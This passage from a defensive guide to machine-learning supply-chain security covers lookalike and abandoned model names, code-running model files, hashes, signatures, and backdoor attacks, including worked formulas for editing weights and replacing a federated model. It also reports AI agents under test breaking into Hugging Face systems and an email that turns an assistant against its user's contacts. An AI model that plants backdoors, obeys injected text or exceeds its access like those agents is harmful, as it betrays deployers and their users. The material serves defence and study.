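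The supplier and the hub intruder have similar capabilities but call for different checks. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) distinguishes a developer who uploads a harmful model from an attacker who has hijacked a respected maintainer's account. Choosing reputable publishers helps against the dishonest developer but not against the hijacker, who took over the account for its reputation.

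### What knowledge changes

The rule leaves out the attacker's knowledge because most knowledge makes an attack easier or stronger but doesn't determine whether it is possible. Duddu and colleagues separate the minimum each attack requires from what improves it. For evasion, the minimum is a single query that returns only a label. The attack improves if the attacker also knows the architecture or weights, sees scores, or sends more queries. Extraction has a higher minimum because the attacker needs many answers to train a copy.

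*FRAME* (2025), a framework for assessing the risk of attacks on machine learning, splits extraction more finely. It has separate rows for attackers who see the model's scores and those who see only its decisions, and for attackers who hold the real training data and those who hold a substitute. That detail helps in estimating the resources an attack would need, but it would add rows to a deployer's first table without adding any attackers.

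Some knowledge does determine which attacks are possible. A stolen password gives an attacker immediate access, so the threat model should record it as a capability. An attacker also has to know the trigger to use a backdoor that someone else planted.

In practice, the line between "stronger" and "possible" is also less firm than the rule implies. In one experiment, Duddu and colleagues tested property inference, in which an attacker learns an overall fact about the training data, such as the proportion of men in it. The attacker trains stand-in models on data with different proportions, learns to tell them apart, and uses the same method to classify the target. On UTKFace, a set of face photographs, the attacker had to decide whether the proportion was 45% or 55%. The attack was right 55% of the time, barely better than chance, when the attacker had trained the stand-ins independently, and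 at least 91% of the time when the stand-ins were extracted from the target by queries.

The attacker technically had the required capability from the start, but no sensible deployer would have worried about an attack that was no better than random guessing. On CelebA, another set of photographs, accuracy rose from 70% to at least 98%, although the starting figure varied widely across the five runs. A "yes" in the table should therefore lead to an estimate of how well the attack would work with the knowledge this attacker could plausibly get.

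More information does not always help an attacker. Duddu and colleagues tried to improve a test of which images were in a model's training data by replacing some of the attacker's own data with reconstructed training images. The test correctly identified more training images as the replaced share rose to half, but it did worse at three-quarters than at half. The researchers suspect that small errors in the reconstructions added up.

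A successful attack can also give the attacker new capabilities, in which case the deployer should apply the rule again, repeating until a round adds no new capabilities. Vassilev and colleagues describe a malicious email that instructs an assistant to send similar emails to everyone in the user's address book. An attacker who could initially influence one inbox can then influence many.

### A test case from 2020

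The choice of attacker affects which attacks a threat model includes. *Security and Privacy Considerations for Machine Learning Models* (Sehatbakhsh, Daw and colleagues, 2020), a white paper for governments, assumes that the attacker is a user who sends inputs through an API and receives labels, possibly with a confidence value for each. It argues that the user cannot affect the weights because the model is already trained, so poisoning and backdoors are "not possible". It then discusses evasion, extraction and attempts to recover information about the training data.

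Under that assumption, the rule gives the same answer, because the user has {input, query} and every route to poisoning or a backdoor requires something else. The paper's examples also fit the assumption well. In one, a loan broker repeatedly queries a government's risk model, learns the threshold below which a loan will not go to a collection agency, and uses it to undercut the competition. In another, someone holding a specially designed picture walks past a camera unseen.

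However, the same paper describes three roles besides the user. "Participants" supply the training data. The provider gathers the data, trains the model, holds the weights and answers the queries. The developer supplies the training algorithm and may be an outside contractor. In the terms used here, a participant has {training data}, the developer has {source code}, and the provider has at least {training data, model, serving}. All three can poison the model or plant a backdoor, provided someone can present the trigger. If an agency buys the model from a provider it has no particular reason to trust, both excluded categories apply again, even though nothing technical has changed.

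The argument from timing is also incomplete, because a model that is already trained when the user receives it may not have been trained honestly. A backdoor planted during training does its damage when the model is in use, so an analysis limited to the period of use can exclude backdoors only if it also assumes that everyone involved earlier was trustworthy.

Even with the user as the only adversary, the exclusion holds only if the model stops learning. Sehatbakhsh and colleagues themselves mention systems that train continuously. If users' inputs feed the next round of training, each user gains training data control, which opens the route {training data, input}. Vassilev and colleagues recount real cases in which users poisoned Microsoft's Tay chatbot in less than 24 hours in 2016 and spammers sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter.

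Sehatbakhsh and colleagues do say that they focus on the period of use and leave training aside. Their conclusion is sound for an agency that trains its own model, controls the process and then freezes the weights. Another organisation can go wrong if it adopts their list of attacks but overlooks this assumption. The defences may not carry over either. For example, they recommend monitoring the API for suspicious queries, but a provider who is the suspected attacker also keeps the logs.

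### Where published schemes disagree

Other schemes put these categories under different headings because each scheme sorts attacks by a different property. *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems* (Chen and Babar, 2022) sorts 52 papers by the target of the attack, with 15 on data, 30 on models and 7 on the surrounding system. Adversarial attacks, which include evasion, appear under both data and models. A backdoor planted through poisoned examples comes under data, but one planted by an outsourced trainer or a model vendor comes under models, as a "neural Trojan". A reader who wants to find out what a supplier could do therefore has to search both categories.

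NIST sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, so one technique can appear several times. In the index for generative AI, prompt injection has a single identifier, NISTAML.018, which appears under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse. Model poisoning instead has three identifiers: .011 for availability, .026 for integrity and .051 for the supply chain. Anyone who measures a defence's coverage by counting identifiers will therefore count some techniques more than once. A better record pairs each technique with a goal, such as "indirect prompt injection, to leak customer emails", because the attacker's capabilities determine which techniques are available and the goal determines which result to guard against.

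The index also omits some attacks that the text covers. Under supply-chain attacks it lists only model poisoning, although the chapter on generative supply chains also discusses data poisoning. Model extraction from generative systems and fine-tuning that removes restrictions both appear in the diagram of generative attacks and in the text, but not in the index.

NIST's list of capabilities has some gaps. Vassilev and colleagues describe attackers who recovered models from a computer's electromagnetic emissions, or with Rowhammer, a technique that disturbs memory cells by repeatedly accessing their neighbours. These attackers need to be close to the hardware or to run code on it, and no NIST capability covers either. A deployer whose model shares a machine with other customers' software should consider adding another customer as an eighth attacker.

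Some of these difficulties have carried over into government guidance. Australia published the original guidance on AI supply chains, then an expanded version in March 2026 with New Zealand's NCSC and agencies from Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The expanded version matches most of its risks to NIST's identifiers, shortened here to their last digits.

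| Risk in the guidance | NIST identifiers |
|---|---|
| Low-quality or biased data | None, as it is not an intentional attack |
| Data poisoning | .012, .013, .021, .023, .024 |
| Training data exposure | .031, .032, .033, .034, .037, .038 |
| Malicious code in a saved model | Part of .05 |
| Model poisoning | .011, .026, .051 |
| Malware hidden in a model's weights or metadata | Part of .05 |
| Evasion | .022, .025 |
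| AI software, infrastructure and hardware, third-party services | No mapping given |

"Part of .05" refers to the whole supply-chain heading, since NIST has no narrower category for malicious code. Vassilev and colleagues deliberately left such code out because they considered it a matter for ordinary cybersecurity. The agencies had to include it, because a deployer who loads an infected file suffers the same damage whichever field the attack belongs to.

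The mapping covers 16 of the 23 specific identifiers in NIST's index. The missing seven are inputs that waste computing time, both forms of prompt injection, misaligned outputs, prompt extraction, leaks from user conversations, and the compromise of connected resources. These omissions are understandable in guidance about supply chains, and New Zealand's NCSC and its partners refer readers to a separate list of risks for language models. But the mapping is not a complete checklist for deployers, because it has no entry for attacks such as a malicious email sent to a deployer's assistant.

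Two of the identifiers under training data exposure also need care. NISTAML.031 is model extraction, which takes the model but not necessarily its training data. NIST's index lists NISTAML.037 as "Training Data Attacks" under privacy, which explains the agencies' choice. But in the text, Vassilev and colleagues attach the same identifier to a passage about poisoning during training, which a defence against leaks would not prevent.

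Neither document has an entry for model substitution, which is the most important gap for anyone using a hosted model. The nearest identifier is .051, but the substitute may just be a cheaper model with nothing malicious in its weights. Under third-party services, New Zealand's NCSC and its partners ask how to avoid risk from a provider's "poor cyber hygiene", which covers careless providers but not dishonest ones. Deployers should create their own entry for substitution, because filing it under model poisoning would probably lead them to choose defences such as checksums, which need a file that deployers of a hosted model never receive.

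### Failures without an attacker

For an attacker with no capabilities, the rule produces an empty list. A system can still fail without an attacker, and an attacker-based scheme does not cover those failures. For example, a model may have learned from bad data, a host may load the wrong settings after an update, or an assistant with access to company files may misread an instruction and delete the wrong folder.

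Published schemes differ on whether to include flaws that arise without an adversary. Vassilev and colleagues exclude flaws that arise outside adversarial use, such as inaccuracy. Chen and Babar count a system's inherent defects as security threats alongside attacks from outside. Duddu and colleagues include discriminatory behaviour among their risks and admit that it needs no adversary, but they assume one who measures it so that it fits their framework. The assumption is artificial but useful, because a model can treat groups unequally by accident and an attacker can make the inequality worse by poisoning the data.

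A careless publisher can also introduce the same flaw as a malicious one. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* notes that people who publish models may add insecure code because they do not know safe practice. A scan of the file might find the dangerous code in either case, but an investigation into the publisher's motives would miss code added through carelessness.

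A deployer therefore needs a second list, of what happens if each component goes wrong for any reason. The two lists will often lead to the same control. If a person has to approve every payment above a certain amount, they can stop a large false invoice whether a criminal tricked the model or the model misread the total.

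## Checking that the model file is the one the supplier published

An attacker can replace a model file without having helped train the model. The attacker only needs somewhere to put the substitute, which could be an account with a similar name, a name its owner has given up, the publisher's own account, or the hub's storage.

### Imitated names

Hugging Face identifies each model by the publisher's account and the model's name, as in EleutherAI/gpt-j-6B. Account names are unique, but anyone can open an account with a name that looks much like the publisher's.

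In 2023, the company Mithril Security showed that an altered model could be published under a name close to the original supplier's. Huynh and Hardouin describe in *PoisonGPT* how they took GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, changed one fact in it and uploaded the result to an account named "EleuterAI", without the "h". When asked who first set foot on the moon, the altered model answered Yuri Gagarin.

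They made the change with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a published method that alters a single matrix of weights. The matrix $W$ turns a vector $k$, which represents the subject of a sentence, into a vector that carries what the model associates with that subject. To attach a new association $v_*$ to the subject $k_*$, ROME replaces $W$ with

$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*},$$

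where $C$ summarises the vectors that this layer receives from ordinary text. Multiplying $W'$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For most other subjects the added term is small, so the model's other answers hardly change.

Huynh and Hardouin then ran both models on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, and found that their accuracy differed by only 0.1%. They concluded that evaluation can hardly detect such an edit. One benchmark on an unrelated subject is weak evidence for this, and a single question about the moon landing would have exposed the edit. But a tester who doesn't know which fact the attacker changed would have to choose from a great many questions.

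Mithril did not take over a real account for the demonstration. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the fake page carried a warning that it was not the real EleutherAI, and Huynh called the model "mostly an educational example with little impact". Mithril was about to launch a product for proving where models come from, so it had a commercial reason to publicise the problem. Still, the demonstration showed that Hugging Face would host an edited model under a nearly identical name, at least until Mithril announced what it had done and Hugging Face disabled the repository.

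HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that spread malware in May 2026 by imitating OpenAI's Privacy Filter release. It copied the release's description almost word for word and included a script, loader.py, that fetched and ran an infostealer (malware that collects passwords and similar secrets) on Windows machines.

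The fake OpenAI repository showed more than 200,000 downloads, but that figure is a poor guide to the number of victims. An earlier version of HiddenLayer's report called it "likely artificially inflated", and users also had to run one of the scripts to become victims. According to heise online's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository*, the fake reached the top of the trending list within 18 hours, and most of its 667 likes came from automated accounts. Deployers should therefore not treat popularity on a hub as evidence that a file is genuine.

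### Abandoned names

A correctly spelled name can also lead to the wrong file. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of Palo Alto Networks' security research group Unit 42, report in *Model Namespace Reuse* that after a publisher deleted its Hugging Face account, anyone could register the account's name and upload a model under the old model's name. Software that requested the model by name would then receive the new account holder's file.

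How much warning the deployer gets depends on what the publisher did before it left. If the publisher just deleted its account, requests for the model fail until an attacker claims the name, and somebody will probably notice the outage. If it first transferred the model to another account, perhaps after a merger, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so the code keeps working and nobody updates it. Once an attacker registers the old name, the redirect stops and the same code starts fetching the attacker's model without any outage.

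Saraf and Balassiano tested whether an attacker could register a deleted publisher's name and supply a different model under it. Google's Vertex AI still offered models whose publishers had deleted their accounts, and marked them as verified. They registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model that opened a connection back to their own server. When they deployed it through Vertex AI, they gained access to the container running the model, which was isolated and had limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where they obtained the permissions of the endpoint that served the model. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models by names an attacker could claim.

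The researchers ran these demonstrations themselves and removed the malicious code afterwards. They report no victims and no criminal use of the method. Google heard about the problem in February 2025 and now scans daily for models whose publishers have disappeared and blocks their deployment. That protects users of Google's catalogue but not a deployer whose code fetches models directly from Hugging Face. Saraf and Balassiano considered the risk still open when they published in September 2025.

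### Publisher accounts and the hub itself

An attacker who controls the publisher's real account doesn't need to imitate it. Huynh and Hardouin saw little risk of this because only EleutherAI's administrators could upload to its account. That protection lasts only as long as the administrators keep control of their passwords and access tokens, the strings of characters that let software act for an account. But Mithril, Unit 42 and whoever made the fake OpenAI repository all succeeded without a stolen account, which suggests that attackers often have easier options.

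An intruder in the hub's systems could alter files from many publishers at once. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. Anyone who had downloaded a model needed to know whether the agents had changed any of the hosted files.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets and said that the company had verified its published software packages as clean. A later Hugging Face timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), is firmer. It states that the attacking agents accessed five customer datasets, apparently connected with the test they were taking, and that no other customer-facing models, datasets or packages were affected.

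This is a company's account of its own breach, although outside forensic specialists helped investigate. The timeline is based on about 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered, so it may be missing actions that left no trace. OpenAI (2026) said on 29 July that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, were helping it check its understanding of what the agents had done in both companies' networks.

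A deployer that recorded a model's hash before 9 July, when the recovered actions began, can download the same version again and compare the hashes without having to trust either company. Hugging Face advised its users, who include publishers, to replace their access tokens as a precaution and to review recent activity on their accounts. A stolen token works until somebody cancels it, even after the hub has removed the intruder.

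### Files that run code when loaded

An attacker who replaces a model file can target the deployer's computer as well as the model. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object in memory, and some of those instructions can call a function with arguments that the file supplies. These calls are normally used to rebuild arrays of numbers, but an attacker can use them to run a command on the machine. The loading program follows the instructions in order, so the command may have run even if a later error stops the load.

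*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) reports that researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face in early 2024, and that the malware exploited this weakness in pickle. Developers added protections, but malicious models that used the same weakness were still turning up in early 2025, according to a report by Zanki that Smith and Ingram cite. New Zealand's NCSC also refers to 2025 research in which malicious serialised files (models saved in formats such as pickle) reached popular hubs without the hubs' security checks flagging them. These findings show that malicious files were available and that some got past the scanners, but not how many people loaded one.

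The fake OpenAI repository of 2026 is a slightly different case because its malware came from a script next to the model. A deployer that inspected only the model file would have missed it.

Keras, a library for building models, lets developers put their own Python functions inside a model as "Lambda layers". Smith and Ingram explain that Keras saved these layers with a Python module that, like pickle, can run code on loading. Versions after 2.12 have a safe mode, but for compatibility Keras still uses the old, vulnerable code when a file comes from an older version. An attacker can therefore target even deployers with a fully updated library by saving a malicious model in the old format.

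### Pinning and hashes

The deployer should first request an exact version of the model. Hugging Face stores each model as a Git repository, and Git gives every saved version, or commit, an identifier computed from its contents and history. Saraf and Balassiano recommend pinning the model, which means putting this identifier in the code that fetches it. An attacker who takes over an abandoned name cannot in practice produce different files with the same identifier. The pinned request will therefore fail unless the attacker copies the original history into the new repository, in which case it will return the original, harmless files.

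Pinning a model to a specific commit protects against a thief who uses a stolen publisher account to upload a new version. This works only if the deployer pins the commit rather than a label such as "main" or "v1.0", because whoever controls the account can move a label to other files. Pinning doesn't protect against a lookalike account if the deployer chose the wrong repository, because the code will reliably fetch the wrong model. An intruder in the hub's systems may also get around pinning by making the hub send different files for the pinned commit.

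A pinned model also stops receiving updates, so the deployer has to repeat its checks whenever it adopts a newer version. New Zealand's NCSC recommends keeping a registry of the versions that the organisation has verified, tested and approved. For sensitive systems, Saraf and Balassiano suggest checking the model, copying it into storage that the deployer controls, and loading it from there. They also advise searching existing code for model names, including in default settings and comments, where people tend to forget them.

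Comparing hashes can reveal that an intruder on the hub has replaced the model file. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. If the hash of the deployer's copy matches the hash of the supplier's file, the two files are identical for all practical purposes. An unrelated file would match by chance with a probability of about $2^{-256}$, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file that matches. PoisonGPT was almost indistinguishable from EleutherAI's original model on a benchmark, but the edit changed the numbers in the file, so its hash would not have matched the original's.

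The check is only as reliable as the source of $H(f)$. If the deployer takes the hash from the same web page as the file, an attacker who can edit that page can replace both. It is safer to get the hash through a separate channel, such as the supplier's own website, or to use one recorded from an earlier download, though the latter can reveal only changes made since that download. The deployer should also hash its stored copy before each load to detect changes an insider has made to the weights in the company's own storage. It should check the tokenizer, the configuration and any scripts in the same way.

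Hashes are less helpful with converted models. Many deployers want a quantised copy, which someone other than the supplier may have made. Quantising rounds the weights and so changes the file, which means the supplier's hash cannot match even if nobody tampered with the model. The deployer can instead verify the original and convert it in-house, although Smith and Ingram cite research in which rounding itself activates behaviour hidden in the weights.

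A matching hash also does not rule out changes made before publication, for example by an intruder on the supplier's build server.

### Signatures

A digital signature links a file to whoever signed it. The signer keeps a private key secret, publishes a matching public key, and computes the signature from the file's hash and the private key. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature belongs to that file. An attacker without the private key cannot produce a valid signature for a different file.

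A model usually consists of several files, and a signature on the weights alone would leave the rest unprotected. The model-signing project of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) therefore signs a list of the hashes of all the model's files. The signer can use an ordinary key or the Sigstore service, which ties the signature to an identity, such as an email account or an automated build process, and records the signature in a public log.

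A signature stops an attacker who can upload files but cannot sign them. This includes someone who breaks into the hub or steals the publisher's hub password, as long as the publisher keeps the signing key somewhere else. If the same login controls both uploading and signing, an attacker who steals the password can upload a replacement file and sign it.

A valid signature is not enough, because anyone can sign their own files. The owner of "EleuterAI" could have validly signed the PoisonGPT model as EleuterAI. The deployer therefore has to decide in advance whose signature it expects, and its software has to reject files with a different signature or none. If the software only displays a warning, an attacker can leave the signature off and hope that somebody ignores the warning. Signatures also don't replace pinning, because the signature on an old version remains valid after the supplier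 has found a fault in it.

A signature can reveal only changes made after signing. If a supplier signs only the finished release, weights that were altered earlier will still carry a genuine signature. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that developers also sign checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, and verify each one before the next stage of training uses it. This gives an outsider less time to make a change without being noticed, but it does not stop someone who holds the signing key from signing an altered checkpoint.

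### Formats, scanning and isolation

A weight-only format prevents the weights file from running code. Safetensors, for example, stores arrays of numbers with their names and shapes, and has no instruction that calls a function. New Zealand's NCSC considers that such formats rarely have significant downsides and recommends using them where possible, along with settings that make a library load only weights. If the supplier offers only a pickle file, the deployer can convert it, but loading it for the conversion can still run code, so this step should be done on an isolated machine.

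A weight-only format such as safetensors stops an attacker from hiding code in a serialised model. It does not stop someone from editing the weights, for example to make the model give false answers about the moon, or from putting malicious code in a script in the same repository. New Zealand's NCSC also warns that malware can be hidden in the weights, split into pieces that antivirus software may not check. In a weight-only file those pieces do nothing on their own, but a separate program could reassemble and run them.

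Scanners search the files for dangerous function calls and known malware. They are good at catching attackers who reuse familiar methods but weaker at detecting new ways of hiding code, as the 2025 cases showed. New Zealand's NCSC says it can be hard to verify how well these tools work, and tells organisations to assess a tool before relying on it. A deployer could start by checking whether its scanner reads the scripts as well as the model files. A clean result also does not show that the model's answers are true.

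Since a scanner can miss malicious code, a model should first be loaded on a machine that holds no passwords or company data and cannot connect to the internet. Unit 42's model had to contact the researchers' server before they could do anything with it, and loader.py had to download its malware. Both would have failed on such a machine. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests recording which functions a model's software normally calls, so that an unexpected attempt to open a file or use the network stands out.

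An attacker can write code that stays inactive in a test environment and acts later, so some isolation should continue in production. The Vertex AI demonstration supports this, because Google's container limited what the researchers could reach after they got their code running. Isolation cannot help with a model that runs no hostile code but gives wrong answers, because the deployer will use those answers outside the container.

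### A bill of materials

The last step is to record what the deployer has installed. An AI bill of materials lists a system's components, and a useful entry for a model would include the publisher, the commit, the hashes, the expected signer, the file format, the training data sources and the software needed to run it. New Zealand's NCSC advises organisations to require a bill of materials from suppliers and to keep it up to date.

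A list of downloaded models and the machines they are on mainly limits how long an attacker benefits from a replacement that somebody else has discovered. It does not block anything by itself. When HiddenLayer exposed the fake OpenAI repository, a company with an accurate list could search it for the name to find which machines to disconnect, instead of having to ask its engineers what they remembered downloading.

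The list needs to include ordinary software too. Smith and Ingram describe an attack from late 2022 on PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Attackers uploaded a malicious package to the public Python package index under the name "torchtriton", which was also the name of a genuine component in PyTorch's own index. Python's installer gave priority to the public copy, which then collected user names, system details and files from people's home directories. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends fixing each software component to a specific version with a verified hash. An installer that enforced the genuine package's hash would have rejected the malicious one.

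A dishonest supplier can put false information in a bill of materials, and the section on training data is especially hard to check. New Zealand's NCSC recommends reproducible builds, in which the developer publishes the components and instructions so that others can rebuild the model and compare hashes. Huynh and Hardouin argue that this is practically impossible for training, because randomness in the hardware and software produces different weights each time and a large model would often cost too much to retrain. Their objection is strong for large language models but weaker for small predictive models and for steps such as converting a file, which a deployer may well be able to repeat exactly. When the deployer can't repeat a step, it has to rely on the supplier's account of how the model was made.

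### A correctly signed file from a dishonest supplier

Suppose a bank buys a model that reads invoices and recommends which ones to pay. The company that trained it has planted a backdoor that makes the model recommend payment whenever a certain phrase appears in an invoice's footer. The company saves the model as a safetensors file, publishes the file's hash on its website and signs the release with its own key.

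A bank can carry out every check correctly and still end up with a model that will help someone steal from it. Suppose the bank pins the commit, the hash matches the one on the supplier's website, and the signature is valid and comes from the expected signer. The weights file cannot run code, the scanner finds no malware, and the model makes no network connections on the isolated machine. The bill of materials is accurate except that it omits a few thousand invoices from the training data, all with the same footer. The checks confirm that the bank has an exact copy of the published model, but they don't detect what the model learned from those invoices.

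The result would be the same if the company were honest but an intruder had altered the model before the company signed it. The bank's checks begin with the published file, so they cannot distinguish these two cases.

The signature is still useful. If the bank later discovers the backdoor, the company will find it hard to deny that it published that file, unless it can show that someone stole its key. Public hashes also let customers compare their copies. If the bank's file matches everyone else's, the company has not prepared a special version for the bank, and more people have a chance to find any backdoor in the file.

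The bank would have to examine the model's behaviour or its weights to find the backdoor. In the meantime, requiring a person to approve large payments would limit what the thief could take.

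## Checking for behaviour hidden in the weights

The bank in the invoice example had the right file but couldn't know what the model had learned. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave this problem its standard form in *BadNets*. In their setup, a user gets a model from a trainer she doesn't fully trust. She keeps back some labelled examples, called the validation set, and accepts the model only if its accuracy on them reaches a target $a^*$.

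Write $F_\Theta$ for the model with weights $\Theta$, $\Theta^*$ for the weights an honest trainer would return, and $\mathcal{A}(F, D)$ for the accuracy of model $F$ on dataset $D$. A dishonest trainer looks for weights $\Theta^{adv}$ that satisfy

$$\mathcal{A}(F_{\Theta^{adv}}, D_{valid}) \ge a^*,$$

$$\mathcal{P}(x) = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; \arg\max F_{\Theta^{adv}}(x) = l(x) \ne \arg\max F_{\Theta^*}(x).$$

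Here $\mathcal{P}(x) = 1$ means that input $x$ contains the trigger, $\arg\max$ picks the label with the highest score, and $l(x)$ is the label the attacker wants. The user accepts the model because it satisfies the inequality, and a model that satisfies the second line misbehaves on triggered inputs. The trainer never sees the validation set but doesn't need to, because the model's response to the trigger cannot affect the measured accuracy as long as the trigger never occurs in the user's examples.

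This trainer may add training examples, change the training settings or write the weights by hand. The user chose the architecture, so the trainer cannot change it to add a separate trigger detector. Gu and colleagues tested whether an ordinary network could learn both to do its normal task and to detect the trigger. They used a classifier for US road signs and added training pictures that had a small image on the sign and a false label.

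| Trigger | Average accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest model) | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

A user with a target of 85% would have accepted all four models. A user who checked each type of sign separately might have questioned the 76.3%, but only with a clean model for comparison, and people who have a clean model rarely outsource the training. The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the backdoored model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

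The paper's other road-sign experiment tested transfer learning, in which a user downloads a model and retrains part of it for a new task. The last layers of the tampered US model were retrained on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The resulting model scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, slightly better than a model built the same way from an untampered original (72.7%). On signs carrying the trigger, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, while the untampered model scored 70.2%. The attacker could strengthen the effect before release by amplifying the neurons that respond to the trigger. Amplifying them twentyfold cut accuracy on triggered signs to 45.1%, but also lowered accuracy on clean signs to 68.3%. The 25% drop mentioned in the paper's abstract comes from this amplified version.

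These were small image classifiers, and the figures are now of historical interest. But the validation set's weakness doesn't depend on model size.

### What the attacker controls

The trainer in *BadNets* controls everything about the training. Other attackers can plant a backdoor with much less.

| What the attacker controls | Who that might be | What the attacker cannot touch |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the training data | The owner of a website that the supplier copies | The training procedure and the weights |
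| The whole training process | A dishonest supplier | The deployer's own tests |
| One participant's updates in joint training | Someone who has infected a phone that takes part | The server and the other participants |
| The weights after deployment | An intruder on the deployer's server | The training |

Of these attackers, only the intruder on the deployer's server leaves a file that fails a hash check, because the others act before publication.

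### Poisoned documents

Anyone who can publish a web page may be able to get text into a language model's training data. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of that data, which for a large model means an impractical number of documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

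They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Half of the models were trained on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for using computing time efficiently, so the largest of these had over 20 times as much clean training text as the smallest. The other half were models of the two smaller sizes, trained on half or double the usual number of tokens per weight. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger.

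The test measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, and a rise of more than 50 counted as a working backdoor. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data during fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

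People have applied the figure of 250 documents more widely than the experiment justifies. It applies to one simple behaviour, producing gibberish, which the team chose because they could measure it without fine-tuning. The threshold for that behaviour is between 100 and 250 documents, and a more complicated behaviour might need more. The largest model had 13 billion weights, which is small compared with today's leading systems. The researchers also put the documents directly into the training set, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the supplier's collection and filtering. Most importantly, they did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training survives the realistic later training that turns a raw model into a product, and they call the earlier evidence on this inconclusive.

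A deployer can no longer treat the size of a supplier's dataset as reassurance. The study does not estimate how many published models contain a backdoor.

### One participant in joint training

The model replacement attack on federated learning exploits the way the server adds $\eta/n$ times the sum of the participants' updates to the joint model $G^t$. Suppose the server picks $m$ participants for a round, the attacker is the last of them, and he wants the round to end with his backdoored model $X$. Bagdasaryan and colleagues set the new joint model equal to $X$:

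$$X = G^t + \frac{\eta}{n}\left[\left(\tilde{L}_m - G^t\right) + \sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\left(L_i - G^t\right)\right].$$

Solving for $\tilde{L}_m$, the model the attacker has to submit, gives

$$\tilde{L}_m = G^t + \frac{n}{\eta}\left(X - G^t\right) - \sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\left(L_i - G^t\right) \approx G^t + \frac{n}{\eta}\left(X - G^t\right).$$

The attacker doesn't know the honest participants' updates, so he drops their sum, which largely cancels out late in training.

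The image experiment had 100 participants, the server picked 10 of them in each round, and $\eta$ was 1, so the scaling factor $n/\eta$ was 100. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the joint model and 0.53 in $X$. If the attacker submits $X$ unchanged, the server moves the weight by only a hundredth of the difference, to 0.5003, and later rounds soon erase the change. He therefore submits $0.50 + 100 \times 0.03 = 3.50$. The server subtracts 0.50, divides the remaining 3.00 by 100, and adds the resulting 0.03 to the weight, making it 0.53. Even if all nine honest participants raised the weight by 0.01 instead of cancelling each other out, together they would add only 0.0009.

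The factor depends on the server's settings as well as the number of participants. With $\eta = 10$, the server would replace the joint model with the plain average of the 10 submissions, and the attacker would need to scale by only 10. An attacker who doesn't know $n$ or $\eta$ can raise the factor each round and watch the effect. A factor below $n/\eta$ moves the joint model only part of the way to $X$, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that this often still produces a good backdoor.

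A submission of 3.50 among values near 0.50 looks easy to spot. However, many federated systems use secure aggregation, which shows the server only the combined updates in order to protect the participants' privacy. If the server does inspect each update, the attacker can train his model to look normal by minimising

$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{class} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{ano},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{class}$ measures errors on the main task and the backdoor, and $\mathcal{L}_{ano}$ measures how unusual the update looks to the server's detector. Honest updates vary a great deal anyway, because people's photographs and messages differ, which gives him room to hide.

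After a single attack, accuracy on the backdoor task declined as honest participants kept training the model. A backdoor for green cars faded sooner than one for cars in front of a striped wall, probably because the honest participants' pictures were more like the green cars. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* also warns that a lone attacker's backdoor may disappear over later rounds. An attacker who controls several participants can renew it. In the image task, controlling 1% of the participants worked as well as poisoning the data of 20%.

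A deployer that buys a jointly trained model should ask who could join the training and whether the server limited each participant's influence. In tests by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, such limits made the attack less effective but also made the joint model less accurate.

### Weights already in use

An intruder who gains access to the deployer's server after training can still change the model's weights. Older attacks of this kind used gradients to choose which weights to change, so the intruder had to run and analyse the victim's model on the server. *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2021) showed that this is unnecessary.

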